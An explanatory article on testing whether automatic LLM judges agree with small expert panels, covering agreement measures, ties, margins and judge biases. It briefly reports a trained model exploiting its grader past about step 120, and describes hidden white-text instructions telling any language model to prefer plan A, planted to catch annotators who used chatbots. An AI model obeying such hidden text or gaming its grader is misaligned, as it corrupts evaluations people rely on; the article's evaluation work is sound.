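# Checking Automatic Preference Judgements Against Small Expert Panels

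## Tasks without an answer key and the automatic judges used on them

An automatic judge is a program, now usually a language model, that scores the outputs of AI systems or picks the better of two. Developers rely on these judges for tasks that have no answer key, such as writing research plans, legal memos and long reports. Because a judge can be wrong in ways that can't be seen from its scores, developers often ask a small panel of human experts to compare some of the same outputs, and then report that the experts agree. The strength of this evidence depends first on which of several kinds of agreement they counted.

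### Two plans for one goal

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write research plans. They printed two plans for the same goal, one from the model before this training and one from after. The goal concerned the manuals for software tools that language models can call. These manuals are written for people and are often incomplete or wrong. Each plan had to describe a fully automatic system that keeps improving the manuals from the models' own experience with the tools.

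The untrained model proposed logging every tool call, looking for mismatches between the log and the manual, and having a language model draft corrections that go live after automatic checks. In the trained model's plan, a small language model also invents tool calls, runs them and records what happens. The system then tries each revised manual on 5% of the traffic and keeps it only if the success rate rises by more than 5%.

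The plan that uses active experiments can uncover faults in features that no model has tried yet, which the plan that uses passive logging cannot. It also needs much more machinery, so someone who has to build it might prefer the simpler plan. There is no reference answer or test to show which plan is better. Building both systems would yield evidence, but slowly, and the outcome would depend on the builders' skill and choice of tools. Goel and colleagues call implementation the ideal evaluation but set it aside as infeasible for open-ended questions.

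Three leading models of 2025 graded the plans against a list of ten requirements instead. Claude-4-Sonnet, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro counted 4, 2 and 2 requirements as satisfied in the untrained model's plan, and 6, 5 and 5 in the trained model's. All three favoured the trained model's plan, but they disagreed on some requirements. According to the untrained model's plan, the system needs no human annotation, yet one of its components is a classifier that learns from edits annotated by humans. Claude-4-Sonnet passed the plan on the requirement of full automation, while the other two failed it and cited the contradiction. Either reading is defensible, since the annotation happens once, before the system starts running. A program that checks plans would have to settle questions like this.

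### What "weakly verifiable" means

School mathematics problems, by contrast, have answers that a program can check. *Tulu 3* (2024), an account of how one family of open language models was trained, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a method in which a simple function checks the model's answer and gives a fixed reward if it is right and nothing otherwise. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) counts a task as verifiable only if a program is almost certain to catch errors and to accept correct solutions. As a rough test of whether a task description is complete enough, it suggests that two experts who each write a checker from the description should produce checkers that accept the same solutions. The tool-manual goal would fail this test by a wide margin.

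A task is weakly verifiable if informed people can judge some outputs better than others, but nobody can check an output both easily and conclusively. This is a working definition, since the term is not settled and researchers use several related terms for roughly the same kind of task.

"Hard to verify" is the loosest of these terms and mostly concerns the effort of checking. It includes tasks that have a right answer but can't be graded by comparison with a stored one, such as writing a long mathematical proof. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) classifies such proofs as "less verifiable".

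The term "fuzzy" emphasises how hard a task's criteria are to specify. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, contrast fuzzy tasks with "crisp" ones, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree. They also separate fuzzy tasks that people judge well from those they judge badly. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy because the criteria are hard to write down, but people do it easily. On other fuzzy tasks, including many in research, human judgement is systematically flawed, and they call these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". This distinction matters for expert panels because a panel can serve as a reference for an automatic judge only where the experts' own judgement is sound. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, use "fuzzy" for tasks that can't be easily and objectively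 verified. They focus on those that experts could judge well but only have time to judge for a few outputs, which are the closest match to "weakly verifiable" tasks.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) calls tasks such as creative writing "non-verifiable", which is an overstatement if taken literally. For creative writing, it cites agreement between expert raters of about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That agreement is moderate, but it is high enough to show that the raters are responding to something in the texts.

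Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, draws the lines with information theory. A task's reliability ceiling is the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the prompt resolves, and whatever is missing from a perfect ceiling splits into two parts:

1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u

Here R* is the ceiling, δ_r is uncertainty that more information would remove, and δ_u is uncertainty that no information would remove, because the answer depends on taste or on the reader. In this scheme, a medical diagnosis has only δ_r, since more tests would settle it, and Majumdar calls such tasks "ideally verifiable". Creative writing has some δ_u and counts as "unverifiable". A research plan plausibly has both, because experiments would settle whether it works but not how much complexity a particular researcher should accept.

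These labels suggest sharper boundaries than the data show. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), metrics that a program can verify explained 13% to 80% of the preferences people share, depending on the field, and substantial gaps remained even in mathematics and coding.

### Three kinds of automatic signal

An automatic preference signal is a verdict or score from an automatic judge. Developers use these signals to compare or train systems, and three kinds are common.

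For a pairwise verdict, a language model reads the task and both outputs, usually with some criteria, and names the better one or declares a tie. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *WebDevJudge*, tested this on pairs of web pages that two models had built for the same request. The judge received the request, the code of both pages, the criteria and, if it could process images, screenshots. Li and colleagues also had the judges grade each page alone and derived a preference from the two grades. GPT-4.1 matched the human label on 70.3% of pairs when it saw the pages together and on 60.9% when it saw them one at a time. Every other model they tested both ways also did better when it saw the pages together. However, a pairwise verdict alone doesn't show how much better the preferred output is.

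A rubric score is the fraction of listed requirements that a grader judges a single output to satisfy. In the study by Goel and colleagues, a language model extracted each goal and its ten requirements from a published paper, and the model that wrote a plan for the goal never saw the requirements. For each requirement, the grader had to name which of seven general guidelines the relevant passage violated, for instance by being too vague or needlessly expensive. The requirement counted as satisfied only if there were no violations.

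*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) formally describes the trade-off in breaking the judgement up like this. Averaging over many small judgements can reduce noise, but partial credit can reward incomplete answers. A plan that meets nine of ten requirements still scores 0.9, even if everything else depends on the one it misses. Scores also depend heavily on the grader. Gemini-2.5-Pro often gave one and a half to two times the score that Claude-4-Sonnet gave, so a rubric score of 0.4 means little unless it can be compared with another system's score from the same grader.

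A reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a single numerical reward, typically without reasons. Developers usually obtain one by training a language model on human comparisons until preferred responses get higher rewards. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) calls such a model a verifier if it assigns clearly higher rewards to correct responses than to incorrect ones. Weakly verifiable tasks have no agreed set of correct responses, so this condition cannot be applied and the rewards can only be compared with what people prefer.

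In practice, the kinds of automatic judge overlap. Ye and Benton turned ordinary language models into reward models, some by putting a rubric in the prompt and others by further training on grades from a stronger language model, which stood in for an expert.

### Why developers want experts, and why so few

Automatic judges can agree and still share an error, and training against a judge makes its errors more harmful. Goel and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model as the grader during training. After about 120 steps, the grader's scores kept rising, but scores from a stronger model that was not used in training began to diverge from them. A stronger model is useful for detecting this problem, but it may share the grader's errors, and no stronger model is available to check frontier models. Human experts provide a reference that does not depend on another model.

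Experts are also slow and expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, and a model can produce plans faster than any panel can read them. Goel and colleagues consulted their human experts only once, at the end of the project. The automatic judge therefore usually rates every item, while a few experts rate a sample. When several experts rate the same item, their majority vote or mean score serves as the expert consensus.

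### Measures of agreement

The win rate is the share of paired comparisons that one system wins, with a tie counting as half. If system A wins 28 of 50 comparisons, loses 16 and ties 6, its win rate is (28 + 3)/50, or 0.62. The direction is whether the win rate is above or below 0.5. Here it is above, which favors A. A win rate describes one rater's view of two systems, so measuring agreement requires comparing it with a second rater's win rate.

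Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. If a judge and an expert name the same winner in 35 of 50 pairs, their raw agreement is 70%. This number is easy to interpret, but leaving out ties can inflate it. When two experts compared web pages without a rubric for Li and colleagues, they agreed on 65.0% of pairs with ties included and 91.3% with ties left out. Dropping disputed items has a similar effect. *SciGen-Verifier* (2026), a paper on checking computer-generated scientific images, reports that an automatic judge agreed with human experts on more than 94% of outputs, but the reference set contained only items on which all three experts agreed.

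Raw agreement also has no fixed zero, since two people tossing coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement is p_o, and p_e is the agreement to expect if each rater kept their overall habits but chose without regard to the item. Suppose an expert and a judge each choose A half the time over 100 pairs:

| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B |
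|---|---|---|
| **Expert picks A** | 35 | 15 |
| **Expert picks B** | 15 | 35 |

They agree on 70 pairs, so p_o is 0.7. By chance, both would pick A in a quarter of cases and B in another quarter, so p_e is 0.5. Kappa is then 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

If both raters instead choose A 80% of the time and still agree on 70% of pairs, chance alone would produce agreement of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa falls to about 0.06. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet came close to this case when they gave pairwise verdicts on the trained and untrained models' plans for machine-learning goals. They agreed on 70.0% of pairs with a kappa of 0.04, which implies that chance accounts for nearly 69 of those 70 points. Two raters can therefore have a low kappa without disagreeing often, if both favour one side so heavily that few pairs are left to show whether they respond to the same things.

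Rank correlation applies when there are more than two items to rank. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. If a judge ranks four systems A, B, C, D and the experts rank them A, C, B, D, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho is based on the difference between each system's two ranks and gives 0.8 for the same example. Both measures range from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. With only two systems and no tie, both must be either −1 or 1, so they show only whether the two rankings agree.

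### Item level and system level

These comparisons can be made at two levels. Item-level agreement means that the judge and the experts prefer the same plan for a given goal, while system-level agreement means that they prefer the same model over many goals. Directional agreement can hold at one level and be weak at the other, so a claim that "experts agree" is incomplete unless the level is specified. For example, if the experts prefer system A on 60 of 100 pairs and the judge also prefers A on 60, both win rates are 0.60 and they agree at the system level. If the two sets of 60 overlap only as much as expected by chance, however, the judge and the experts agree on just 52 pairs, and kappa is zero.

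Goel and colleagues report a milder case of the same kind. The majority vote of their three model judges reached a kappa of 0.297 with the expert consensus, which they read as noisy on single samples but useful in aggregate. The average rubric scores on the machine-learning goals look much steadier than that:

| Grader | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 23.2% | 30.2% |
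| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 35.6% | 40.9% |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 18.1% | 23.2% |

The strictest and most lenient graders differ by almost a factor of two on the untrained model, but all three rate the trained model higher.

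## How a directional agreement test is run

A directional agreement test checks whether experts who read the research plans prefer the trained model, as the three model judges did. The tester picks two systems to compare, draws a sample of tasks, hides which system wrote which output and collects the experts' choices. Most of what can go wrong happens in these steps, and the remaining arithmetic is easy. The tester computes one win rate from the experts' choices and another from the judge's, then checks whether both fall on the same side of 50%.

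### Choosing the comparison and the tasks

The experts should look at the comparison that the judge's verdict is meant to settle. With more than two systems, that comparison has to be chosen carefully, because many of the available ones are easy. In *ReFigBench*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026) had coding agents rebuild figures from scientific papers as editable PowerPoint slides. They tested ten combinations of language model, harness (the software that gives the model its tools and runs its code) and workflow. The workflow was either direct, in which the agent wrote a program with a general slide library, or specialised, in which it used a toolchain built for slides. GPT-5.4 scored every slide out of 100, and human annotators, whom Fan and colleagues do not describe as experts, compared slides in pairs.

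Ten configurations make 45 pairs. The judge's mean scores put the same configuration ahead as the human choices did in 42 of them. However, Fan and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the specialised workflow helps a given model in a given harness, and only five of the 45 pairs bear on that. In those five, the directions matched three times:

| Model and harness | Judge's score, specialised minus direct | Human rating, specialised minus direct |
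|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | +3.2 | +159 |
| GPT-5.5 in Claude Code | −2.2 | −30 |
| MiniMax-M3 in Claude Code | +0.04 | +47 |
| MiMo-v2.5 in Claude Code | −2.4 | +40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | −3.0 | +2 |

The human ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means winning ten times as often as losing. The 2-point lead for Claude Opus 4.6 is far smaller than its margin of error, so the humans had no clear preference for the judge to contradict. The conflict over MiMo-v2.5 is more genuine. The match for MiniMax-M3 is partly luck, since the judge's difference changed sign when Fan and colleagues ran the judge again.

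Fan and colleagues attribute the conflicts to a difference in criteria. The specialised workflow tends to replace connectors, the lines that stay attached when someone moves a box, with loose shapes that look the same. The rubric deducts points for this, while the annotators mostly rewarded how the slide looked, although their instructions told them to weigh both. More than half of the 42 matches come from pairs comparing GPT-5.5 with a weaker model, so citing all 42 to support the judge's verdict on workflows would mean relying mostly on comparisons unrelated to workflows.

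The choice of tasks can distort the result in a similar way. If the sample is drawn at random from the tasks that the judge rated, the experts' result can apply to all of them. If someone picks tasks on which the judge was confident, agreement will probably be higher than on the full set. Goel and colleagues gave their experts 100 of the 685 machine-learning goals in their test set. All 685 come from papers that two leading conferences selected for talks or special mention, so the result may not apply to more routine research.

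### Blinding the outputs and collecting the choices

An expert who knows which output comes from the new system may favour it or hold it to a higher standard. The organiser therefore gives the outputs neutral labels, such as A and B, and shuffles their order for each task so that a habit of picking the first one can't help either system.

Language models also tend to favour a reply because of its position, so the judge needs the same precaution. In *MindTailor*, Han, Cho and Bak (2026) built a system that writes supportive replies to people who describe emotional distress on Reddit. They had a language model compare its replies with those of other systems, and ran each comparison three times in each order. A judge that always picked the first reply would therefore give each system three votes.

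Neutral labels don't hide a plan's length. Goel and colleagues found in early experiments that training on rubric scores made plans much longer, since a longer plan tends to touch on more of the requirements. Model judges also tend to favour length for its own sake. Without a limit, the trained model's plans would have been easy to recognise, and if the experts shared the judge's preference for long plans, this would have looked like agreement about quality. Goel and colleagues therefore penalised plans of more than 750 words during training.

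The experts' choices also have to be independent of the automatic judge. In the study by Goel and colleagues, the experts first compared the two plans and gave reasons, and only then saw the ten requirements that the model judges used. They were told not to go back and change their ratings. If they had read the requirements first, they might have based their choices on them, and their agreement with the model judges would have shown only that people and models can apply the same requirements.

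An expert might simply ask a chatbot for the answer. Goel and colleagues caught one annotator doing this in a pilot. They then added warnings to the instructions, along with sentences in white type that would be visible to a language model but not to a person. One told any language model to prefer plan A on soundness, and another asked for an odd phrase in the written justification. These sentences would probably expose an expert who pasted the document into a chatbot. Chatbot use is a bigger problem here than in most annotation work, because it turns the human reference into a second automatic judge.

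### Comparing the signs

At the item level, suppose the judge scores both outputs for task *i*. Its margin is

m_i = s(A_i) − s(B_i)

where s is the judge's score. Write the expert's choice e_i as +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for a tie. The judge and the expert agree on the task if the sign of m_i equals e_i, and item-level directional agreement is the share of tasks on which they do, usually with ties left out. A judge that only names a winner supplies the sign directly and has no margin.

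At the system level, let W_J be system A's win rate according to the judge and W_E its win rate according to the experts. They agree if

sign(W_J − ½) = sign(W_E − ½)

For one pair of systems, this test gives a single yes-or-no result, so a judge that picked the better system by coin toss would pass half the time.

The test also ignores the size of the difference, so a judge and a panel can agree on direction while differing widely on how much better one system is. Han and colleagues compared their system, MindTailor, with MentalAgora, an earlier system in which several simulated counsellors debate before replying. With both systems running on the same language model, the judge GPT-4o-mini preferred MindTailor's reply in 85% of comparisons. Five evaluators with graduate training in psychology ranked the replies of four systems from best to worst, giving MindTailor an average rank of 2.12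 and MentalAgora 2.14. The direction is the same, but the experts saw almost no difference. Against plain prompting, the judge preferred MindTailor less often, in 75% of comparisons, yet the experts' average ranks were more than a full place apart (2.12 against 3.26). Ranks and win rates aren't the same measure, but the judge's larger win rate did not go with the experts' stronger preference.

The system-level test comes from machine translation, where developers had to decide whether a new version of a translation system was good enough to release. Researchers had long assessed automatic metrics by how closely their scores correlated with human ratings. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann et al., 2021) proposed a measure closer to the developers' decision, the share of system pairs in which the metric and the human raters favour the same system. The Conference on Machine Translation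 adopted this measure for its yearly metrics competition. In 2023 the organisers began to credit metrics at the item level for predicting ties correctly. In 2024 they replaced the system-level measure with a "soft" version that compares how confident the metric and the humans are that one system is better, so a metric loses little for favouring the wrong system when the two are nearly tied.

### Ties

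How ties are treated can change item-level agreement by ten or twenty points. Exact agreement normally requires the same verdict out of three (A, B or tie), while directional agreement normally leaves ties out. Han and colleagues report 0.64 exact and 0.74 directional agreement between GPT-4o-mini and human raters. GPT-4o-mini almost never returned a tie when comparing MindTailor with other systems, so nearly every tie from a human rater in those comparisons would count as a disagreement under the exact measure. Human ties on only about one comparison in seven would be enough to explain the whole gap between the two figures.

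The gap also affects whether the judge seems as reliable as a person. For comparison, Han and colleagues cite an earlier study of chatbot answers, in which agreement between humans was 0.63 on the exact measure and 0.81 on the directional measure. GPT-4o-mini matches the humans on exact agreement but falls short of them on directional agreement.

Fan and colleagues had many more ties, which made up 1,280 (30%) of their annotators' 4,270 valid verdicts. On the 2,990 decisive verdicts, the sign of the judge's margin matched the human choice 72.4% of the time. To include the ties, they had to decide how close the judge's two scores must be to count as equal. They tried differences of zero, up to two points and up to five points, and agreement was 51.2%, 52.6% and 50.9%, with a kappa between 0.25 and 0.28. Both sets of figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "72%" will probably overestimate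 how often the judge matches people.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with a person more often than two people agree with each other. For the 154 pairs of slides with verdicts from more than one annotator, the annotators agreed 59.1% of the time. The conclusion holds if that figure leaves out ties, as the judge's 72.4% does. If it allows for ties as a third answer, it should be compared with the judge's 51% to 53%, and two people agree more often than the judge and a person do.

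At the system level, the problem disappears. With a tie counting as half a win,

W − ½ = (wins − losses) / 2n

where n is the number of comparisons including ties. Adding ties pulls the win rate towards one half but can't carry it across. In the earlier example of 28 wins, 16 losses and 6 ties, dropping the ties only moves the win rate from 0.62 to 0.64. A paper that claims only system-level direction can therefore treat ties either way, while an item-level percentage means little until the reader knows what happened to them.

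### Agreement depends on the judge's margin

The 72.4% also averages over very different cases. Fan and colleagues sorted the decisive verdicts by the size of the judge's margin, using one run of the judge and then the mean score from three runs:

| Judge's margin (points of 100) | Agreement, one run | Agreement, mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| under 2 | 46.7% of 306 | 53.2% of 395 |
| 2 to 5 | 58.2% of 610 | 60.7% of 624 |
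| 5 to 10 | 70.2% of 816 | 75.7% of 842 |
| 10 or more | 87.0% of 1,258 | 90.9% of 1,090 |

Where the margin was smallest, the judge did no better than random guessing. The 46.7% is slightly below one half, but with 306 verdicts the difference could easily be due to chance. The judge probably did poorly here because its scores are noisy. When it scored the same slide again, the score typically shifted by about three points, so a margin of less than two points could have gone either way. Fan and colleagues therefore advise treating such margins as ties.

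An overall agreement figure therefore depends on how many clear-cut pairs are in the sample. In this sample, 42% of the decisive verdicts concerned pairs with a margin of ten points or more. If each of the four bands had held the same number of verdicts, the same judge would have reached about 65.5%. The effect also appears in the comparisons that matter most to the study, pairs that differed only in workflow, where the judge matched the humans 65.1% of the time, against 75.3% on all other pairs. Two judges with a reported agreement of 72% in different papers may therefore differ considerably in quality.

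### The experts' verdict on research plans

Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners. For each of the 100 goals, three experts compared the two plans. They were allotted 45 minutes per comparison, a total of 225 hours. The experts scored each plan from 1 to 10 for how useful it would be to an average graduate student carrying it out. They also chose the better plan on each of five criteria. They could answer "neutral" on these, but were asked to do so sparingly.

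The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of annotations, with a margin of error of 5.3 points. The average scores were 7.89 for the trained model and 7.31 for the untrained one, where 8 stood for a clear plan with only minor mistakes. The rubric scores also favour the trained model, so they pass the test for this pair of systems.

The paper's abstract gives the result as 70% of research *goals*, while the results section gives it as 70% of *annotations*. The three experts were unanimous on 33 goals, 31 for the trained model and 2 against. If no expert gave both plans the same score, 210 of the 300 annotations favoured the trained model, and 93 of those came from the 31 unanimous goals. The other 117 must come from the 67 goals on which the experts split, so the trained model must have won 50 of these by two votes to one. That would give it a majority on 81 goals, not 70. Equal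 scores would change this number, so the annotation figure is safer to quote.

The tally of 31 to 2 adds little to the 70% figure, though it looks much more impressive. If three experts each favoured the trained model 70% of the time, whatever the goal, they would all choose it on 0.7³, or 34%, of goals and all reject it on 0.3³, or 3%. Out of 100 goals, that is about 34 to 3, very close to the actual tally. Counting only unanimous cases exaggerates any lead, because the weaker side rarely wins all three votes. The counts also suggest that the experts hardly agreed about which particular goals the trained model handled better. Equal scores could explain some of this, since they make unanimity rarer.

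On single goals, the GPT-5-Thinking judge matched the majority of the three experts 75.3% of the time (kappa 0.44), Gemini-2.5-Pro 73.9% (0.27), and Claude-4-Sonnet 50.0% (0.08). The majority vote of the three judges matched the experts on 69.2% of goals (kappa 0.297). This is below GPT-5-Thinking's rate alone, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure that the other two judges made the vote worse.

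### Direction on each criterion

On the separate criteria, the experts favoured the trained model for addressing the requirements (77.1%), soundness (72.5%) and predicted outcomes (73.4%). It did worse on how clear the plan was to carry out (43.7%) and on feasibility (36.4%), which the instructions defined as having few unnecessary steps and little unnecessary complexity. The two plans for tool manuals show the same trade-off.

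Goel and colleagues also had the three model judges compare plans under instructions similar to the experts'. They report each judge's overall win rate for this pair of models but no win rates for single criteria. For those, they give the judge's raw agreement with the expert majority and the kappa, and these two numbers are enough to recover the direction. Suppose the expert majority favours the trained model on a share h of goals and the judge favours it on a share j. The agreement expected by chance is then

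p_e = hj + (1 − h)(1 − j) = ½ + 2(h − ½)(j − ½)

This is above one half only if h and j lie on the same side of one half. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives p_e = (p_o − κ)/(1 − κ). For Gemini-2.5-Pro on clarity, p_o is 0.500 and kappa is 0.088, so p_e is 0.45, and the judge leaned the opposite way from the experts. The same calculation for every judge and criterion, assuming that the published figures leave out ties, gives:

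| Criterion | Experts' win rate for the trained model | GPT-5-Thinking | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Claude-4-Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses requirements | 77.1% | same (0.76) | same (0.78) | same (0.80) |
| Soundness | 72.5% | same (0.71) | same (0.77) | same (0.68) |
| Predicted outcomes | 73.4% | same (0.64) | same (0.75) | same (0.57) |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% | about even (0.49) | opposite (0.45) | same (0.54) |
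| Feasibility | 36.4% | same (0.62) | same (0.56) | same (0.66) |
| Overall | 70.0% | same (0.56) | same (0.64) | opposite (0.46) |

The judges preferred the same model as the experts on every criterion except clarity, including feasibility, where the trained model lost. This is better evidence for the judges than the overall result alone, because a judge that favoured the longer or more elaborate plan on every criterion would have got feasibility wrong.

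Claude-4-Sonnet agreed with the experts on all five criteria, but its overall preference leaned slightly the other way. Across all 685 machine-learning goals, it preferred the trained model's plan 51.8% of the time, which is so close to even that a different sample of 100 goals could put it on either side. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro had clearer preferences, choosing the trained model's plan 62.2% and 80.0% of the time.

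The experts also graded the plans against the ten requirements. Both they and the judge, GPT-5-Thinking, scored the trained model's plans higher, but they disagreed widely on how good the plans were in absolute terms. The experts marked 73.8% of the requirements as satisfied by the untrained model's plans and 79.8% as satisfied by the trained model's, while GPT-5-Thinking's figures on the full test set were 18.1% and 23.2%. The experts were instructed to be strict and to fail a plan for any weakness, but they tended to pass a requirement if the plan addressed it at all. When most of the experts failed a requirement, each judge also failed it at least 89% of the time. When most of them passed it, the judges agreed in fewer than half of the cases.

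### Where the reward and the experts part ways

Goel and colleagues state that the grader used in training can be imperfect as long as it is directionally correct. Their grader was a copy of the original model, and after about step 120 its scores diverged from those of the stronger Claude-4-Sonnet, a warning that it might no longer be directionally correct.

The scores for individual guidelines show where the two graders disagreed. Both scored the plans as more specific as training went on, but after about step 140 only the original model's scores kept rising. Goel and colleagues read the later plans and found more superfluous detail, which may have led the original model, the weaker grader, to score them too highly. On cost and effort, the original model rated the plans as increasingly efficient, while Claude-4-Sonnet rated them as less and less efficient. The experts' low score for feasibility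 supports Claude-4-Sonnet's rating. On this criterion, the reward was pushing the model in the wrong direction, even though the overall direction was right.

Goel and colleagues kept the model from step 100, before the divergence, and the experts saw no other trained version. The experts' approval therefore doesn't cover what the same reward would have produced with longer training. A panel that approves one version has tested the direction of the judge's preference between that version and the starting model, but the judge's scores for later versions need a separate check.

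### The domains that no expert checked

The experts read plans for machine-learning goals only. Goel and colleagues trained two further models in the same way, one on medical papers and one on recent preprints from eight fields, among them physics, economics and mathematics. For these they relied entirely on model judges. The rubric scores rose in both domains according to all three judges. The pairwise verdicts look quite different:

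| Domain | GPT-5-Thinking | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Claude-4-Sonnet | Mean of the three | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 62.2% | 80.0% | 51.8% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Preprints from eight fields | 55.9% | 64.8% | 29.3% | 50.0% | not asked |
| Medicine | 60.7% | 69.1% | 28.5% | 52.8% | not asked |

For the preprints, the three win rates average exactly 50%, but a majority vote among the judges would favour the trained model by two to one. Claude-4-Sonnet's results also conflict across methods. As a rubric grader, it scored the trained medical model higher than the untrained one (43.5% of requirements against 38.8%), but in side-by-side comparisons it preferred the untrained model's plans more than 70% of the time.

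Experts would be most useful in these two domains, because the automatic signals disagree about which model is better. The expert result from machine learning is a poor substitute because every judge there put the trained model ahead over the full test set, on both rubric scores and pairwise verdicts, so the experts confirmed a direction that was hardly in dispute. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that cost and access to experts kept them to one domain. No human has yet compared the medical plans, so the claim that the training improves them rests on the rubric scores.

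## Why a noisy judge can get the direction right and a better one can get it wrong

A judge that agrees with experts on 60% of individual items can pick the better of two systems while a judge that agrees on 71% picks the worse one. This can happen because errors that mostly hurt the better system can reverse the measured difference between the two, whereas errors that hurt both equally only shrink it.

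### From single verdicts to a win rate

Suppose experts compare systems X and Y on many tasks and prefer X's output on a share w of them. For simplicity, assume there are no ties. When the experts prefer X, the judge agrees with probability a, and when they prefer Y, it agrees with probability b.

The judge picks X in two situations. It does so correctly on a share wa of the tasks, and by mistake on a share (1 − w)(1 − b), where the experts preferred Y. Its win rate for X is therefore

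W_J = wa + (1 − w)(1 − b)

Subtracting one half and rearranging gives

W_J − ½ = (a + b − 1)(w − ½) + (a − b)/2

The first term is the experts' margin, w − ½, times a factor of a + b − 1. This factor is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that picks at random. For any judge that picks X more often when the experts prefer X than when they prefer Y, the factor is positive, so the first term has the right sign. The second term does not depend on the experts' margin, so it favours one system even when the experts are evenly split.

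With even-handed errors, a equals b and the head start disappears. The judge's margin is then 2a − 1 times the experts' margin, which is smaller but has the same sign as long as the judge is right more than half the time. If b is larger than a, the head start goes to Y. The judge then names Y as the better system whenever X's true lead is too small to make up for it, that is, whenever

½ < w < ½ + (b − a) / (2(a + b − 1))

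The two judges from the opening show both outcomes. The experts prefer X on 60 of 100 tasks, and the judges' verdicts divide as follows:

| | Even-handed judge (a = 0.60, b = 0.60) | Lopsided judge (a = 0.65, b = 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts prefer X, judge picks X | 36 | 39 |
| Experts prefer X, judge picks Y | 24 | 21 |
| Experts prefer Y, judge picks Y | 24 | 32 |
| Experts prefer Y, judge picks X | 16 | 8 |
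| Item-level agreement | 60% | 71% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Judge's win rate for X | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The lopsided judge is right more often than the even-handed one, whichever system the experts prefer, and its kappa is more than twice as high. But its errors don't cancel out as well. The even-handed judge counts 24 of X's wins as losses and 16 of its losses as wins, so X drops from 60 wins to 52 and stays ahead. The lopsided judge makes only 21 errors against X but only 8 in its favour, so X drops to 47 and falls behind.

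By the inequality above, this lopsided judge gets the direction wrong whenever the experts' win rate for X is between 50% and 66.7%. At 70% it would narrowly get the direction right, giving X a win rate of 51.5%. If Y were the better system, the judge would always get the direction right, but it would overstate Y's lead when the experts preferred Y on fewer than about 64% of tasks and understate it above that. So the same judge can pass a directional test on one pair of systems and fail on another, and a pass on a pair with a wide lead is weak evidence about a close one.

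Collecting more data also helps only with the even-handed judge. The two-point lead it shows is easy to miss in a small sample, but automatic verdicts are cheap, so the developer can collect more. With the lopsided judge, more verdicts only make the wrong answer look more certain.

### Where lopsided errors come from

Whether a judge's errors favour one system depends on the two systems as well as on the judge. Shuffling the order evens out a preference for the first output, but not a preference for longer outputs, because an output's length is the same in either position.

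Suppose a judge picks the longer output in one comparison in five and agrees with the experts 75% of the time on the rest. If X and Y are equally likely to write the longer output, the judge agrees with the experts 70% of the time both when they prefer X (a) and when they prefer Y (b). If the experts prefer X in 60% of comparisons, the judge then prefers it in 54%. If Y always writes more, a falls to 0.60 and b rises to 0.80, and the judge favours X overall only if the experts prefer X more than 75% of the time. The length penalty that Goel and colleagues applied to research plans therefore matters for the direction of their result.

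Judges have other preferences besides length. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's guidance on auditing judges also warns of undue weight on grammar and formatting, and of higher scores for outputs from related models. Researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University tested the effect of presentation by rewriting answers. GPT-4o reversed its choice in 39.4% of cases after they turned answers into comprehensive lists, and in 36.6% after they changed the length, according to *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (EconoTimes, November 2026). GPT-4o is now an old model, and some of the reversals may be noise, since a judge can also change its verdict on an unchanged pair.

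A language model judge may prefer text from related models because it can predict that text more easily. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) examined how ratings by language models and by people varied with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The models rated low-perplexity text higher than people did, whether or not the models had written it. If two models from one company learned from similar data, each probably predicts the other's text well, which would give both an advantage when either is the judge.

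However, a judge that rates its own outputs highly may be right, if it is the better writer. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier studies for confusing real differences in quality with bias. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out another confusion. A model that got a question wrong is also likely to misjudge answers to it, and may pick a wrong answer regardless of who wrote it. They estimate that correcting for this could reduce the error in measurements of self-preference by 89.6%. These corrections help explain a judge's behaviour, but the direction depends only on the gap between a and b, whatever its cause.

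The judge's instructions can also favour one system. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tested judges on marketing ideas, notes that prompts rewarding clarity, brevity and structure will favour models such as OpenAI's o3. The judges also favoured different models, and replacing one judge with another often changed the models' ranking. The Spearman correlation between the judges' rankings and those of human panels was typically 0.35 or less.

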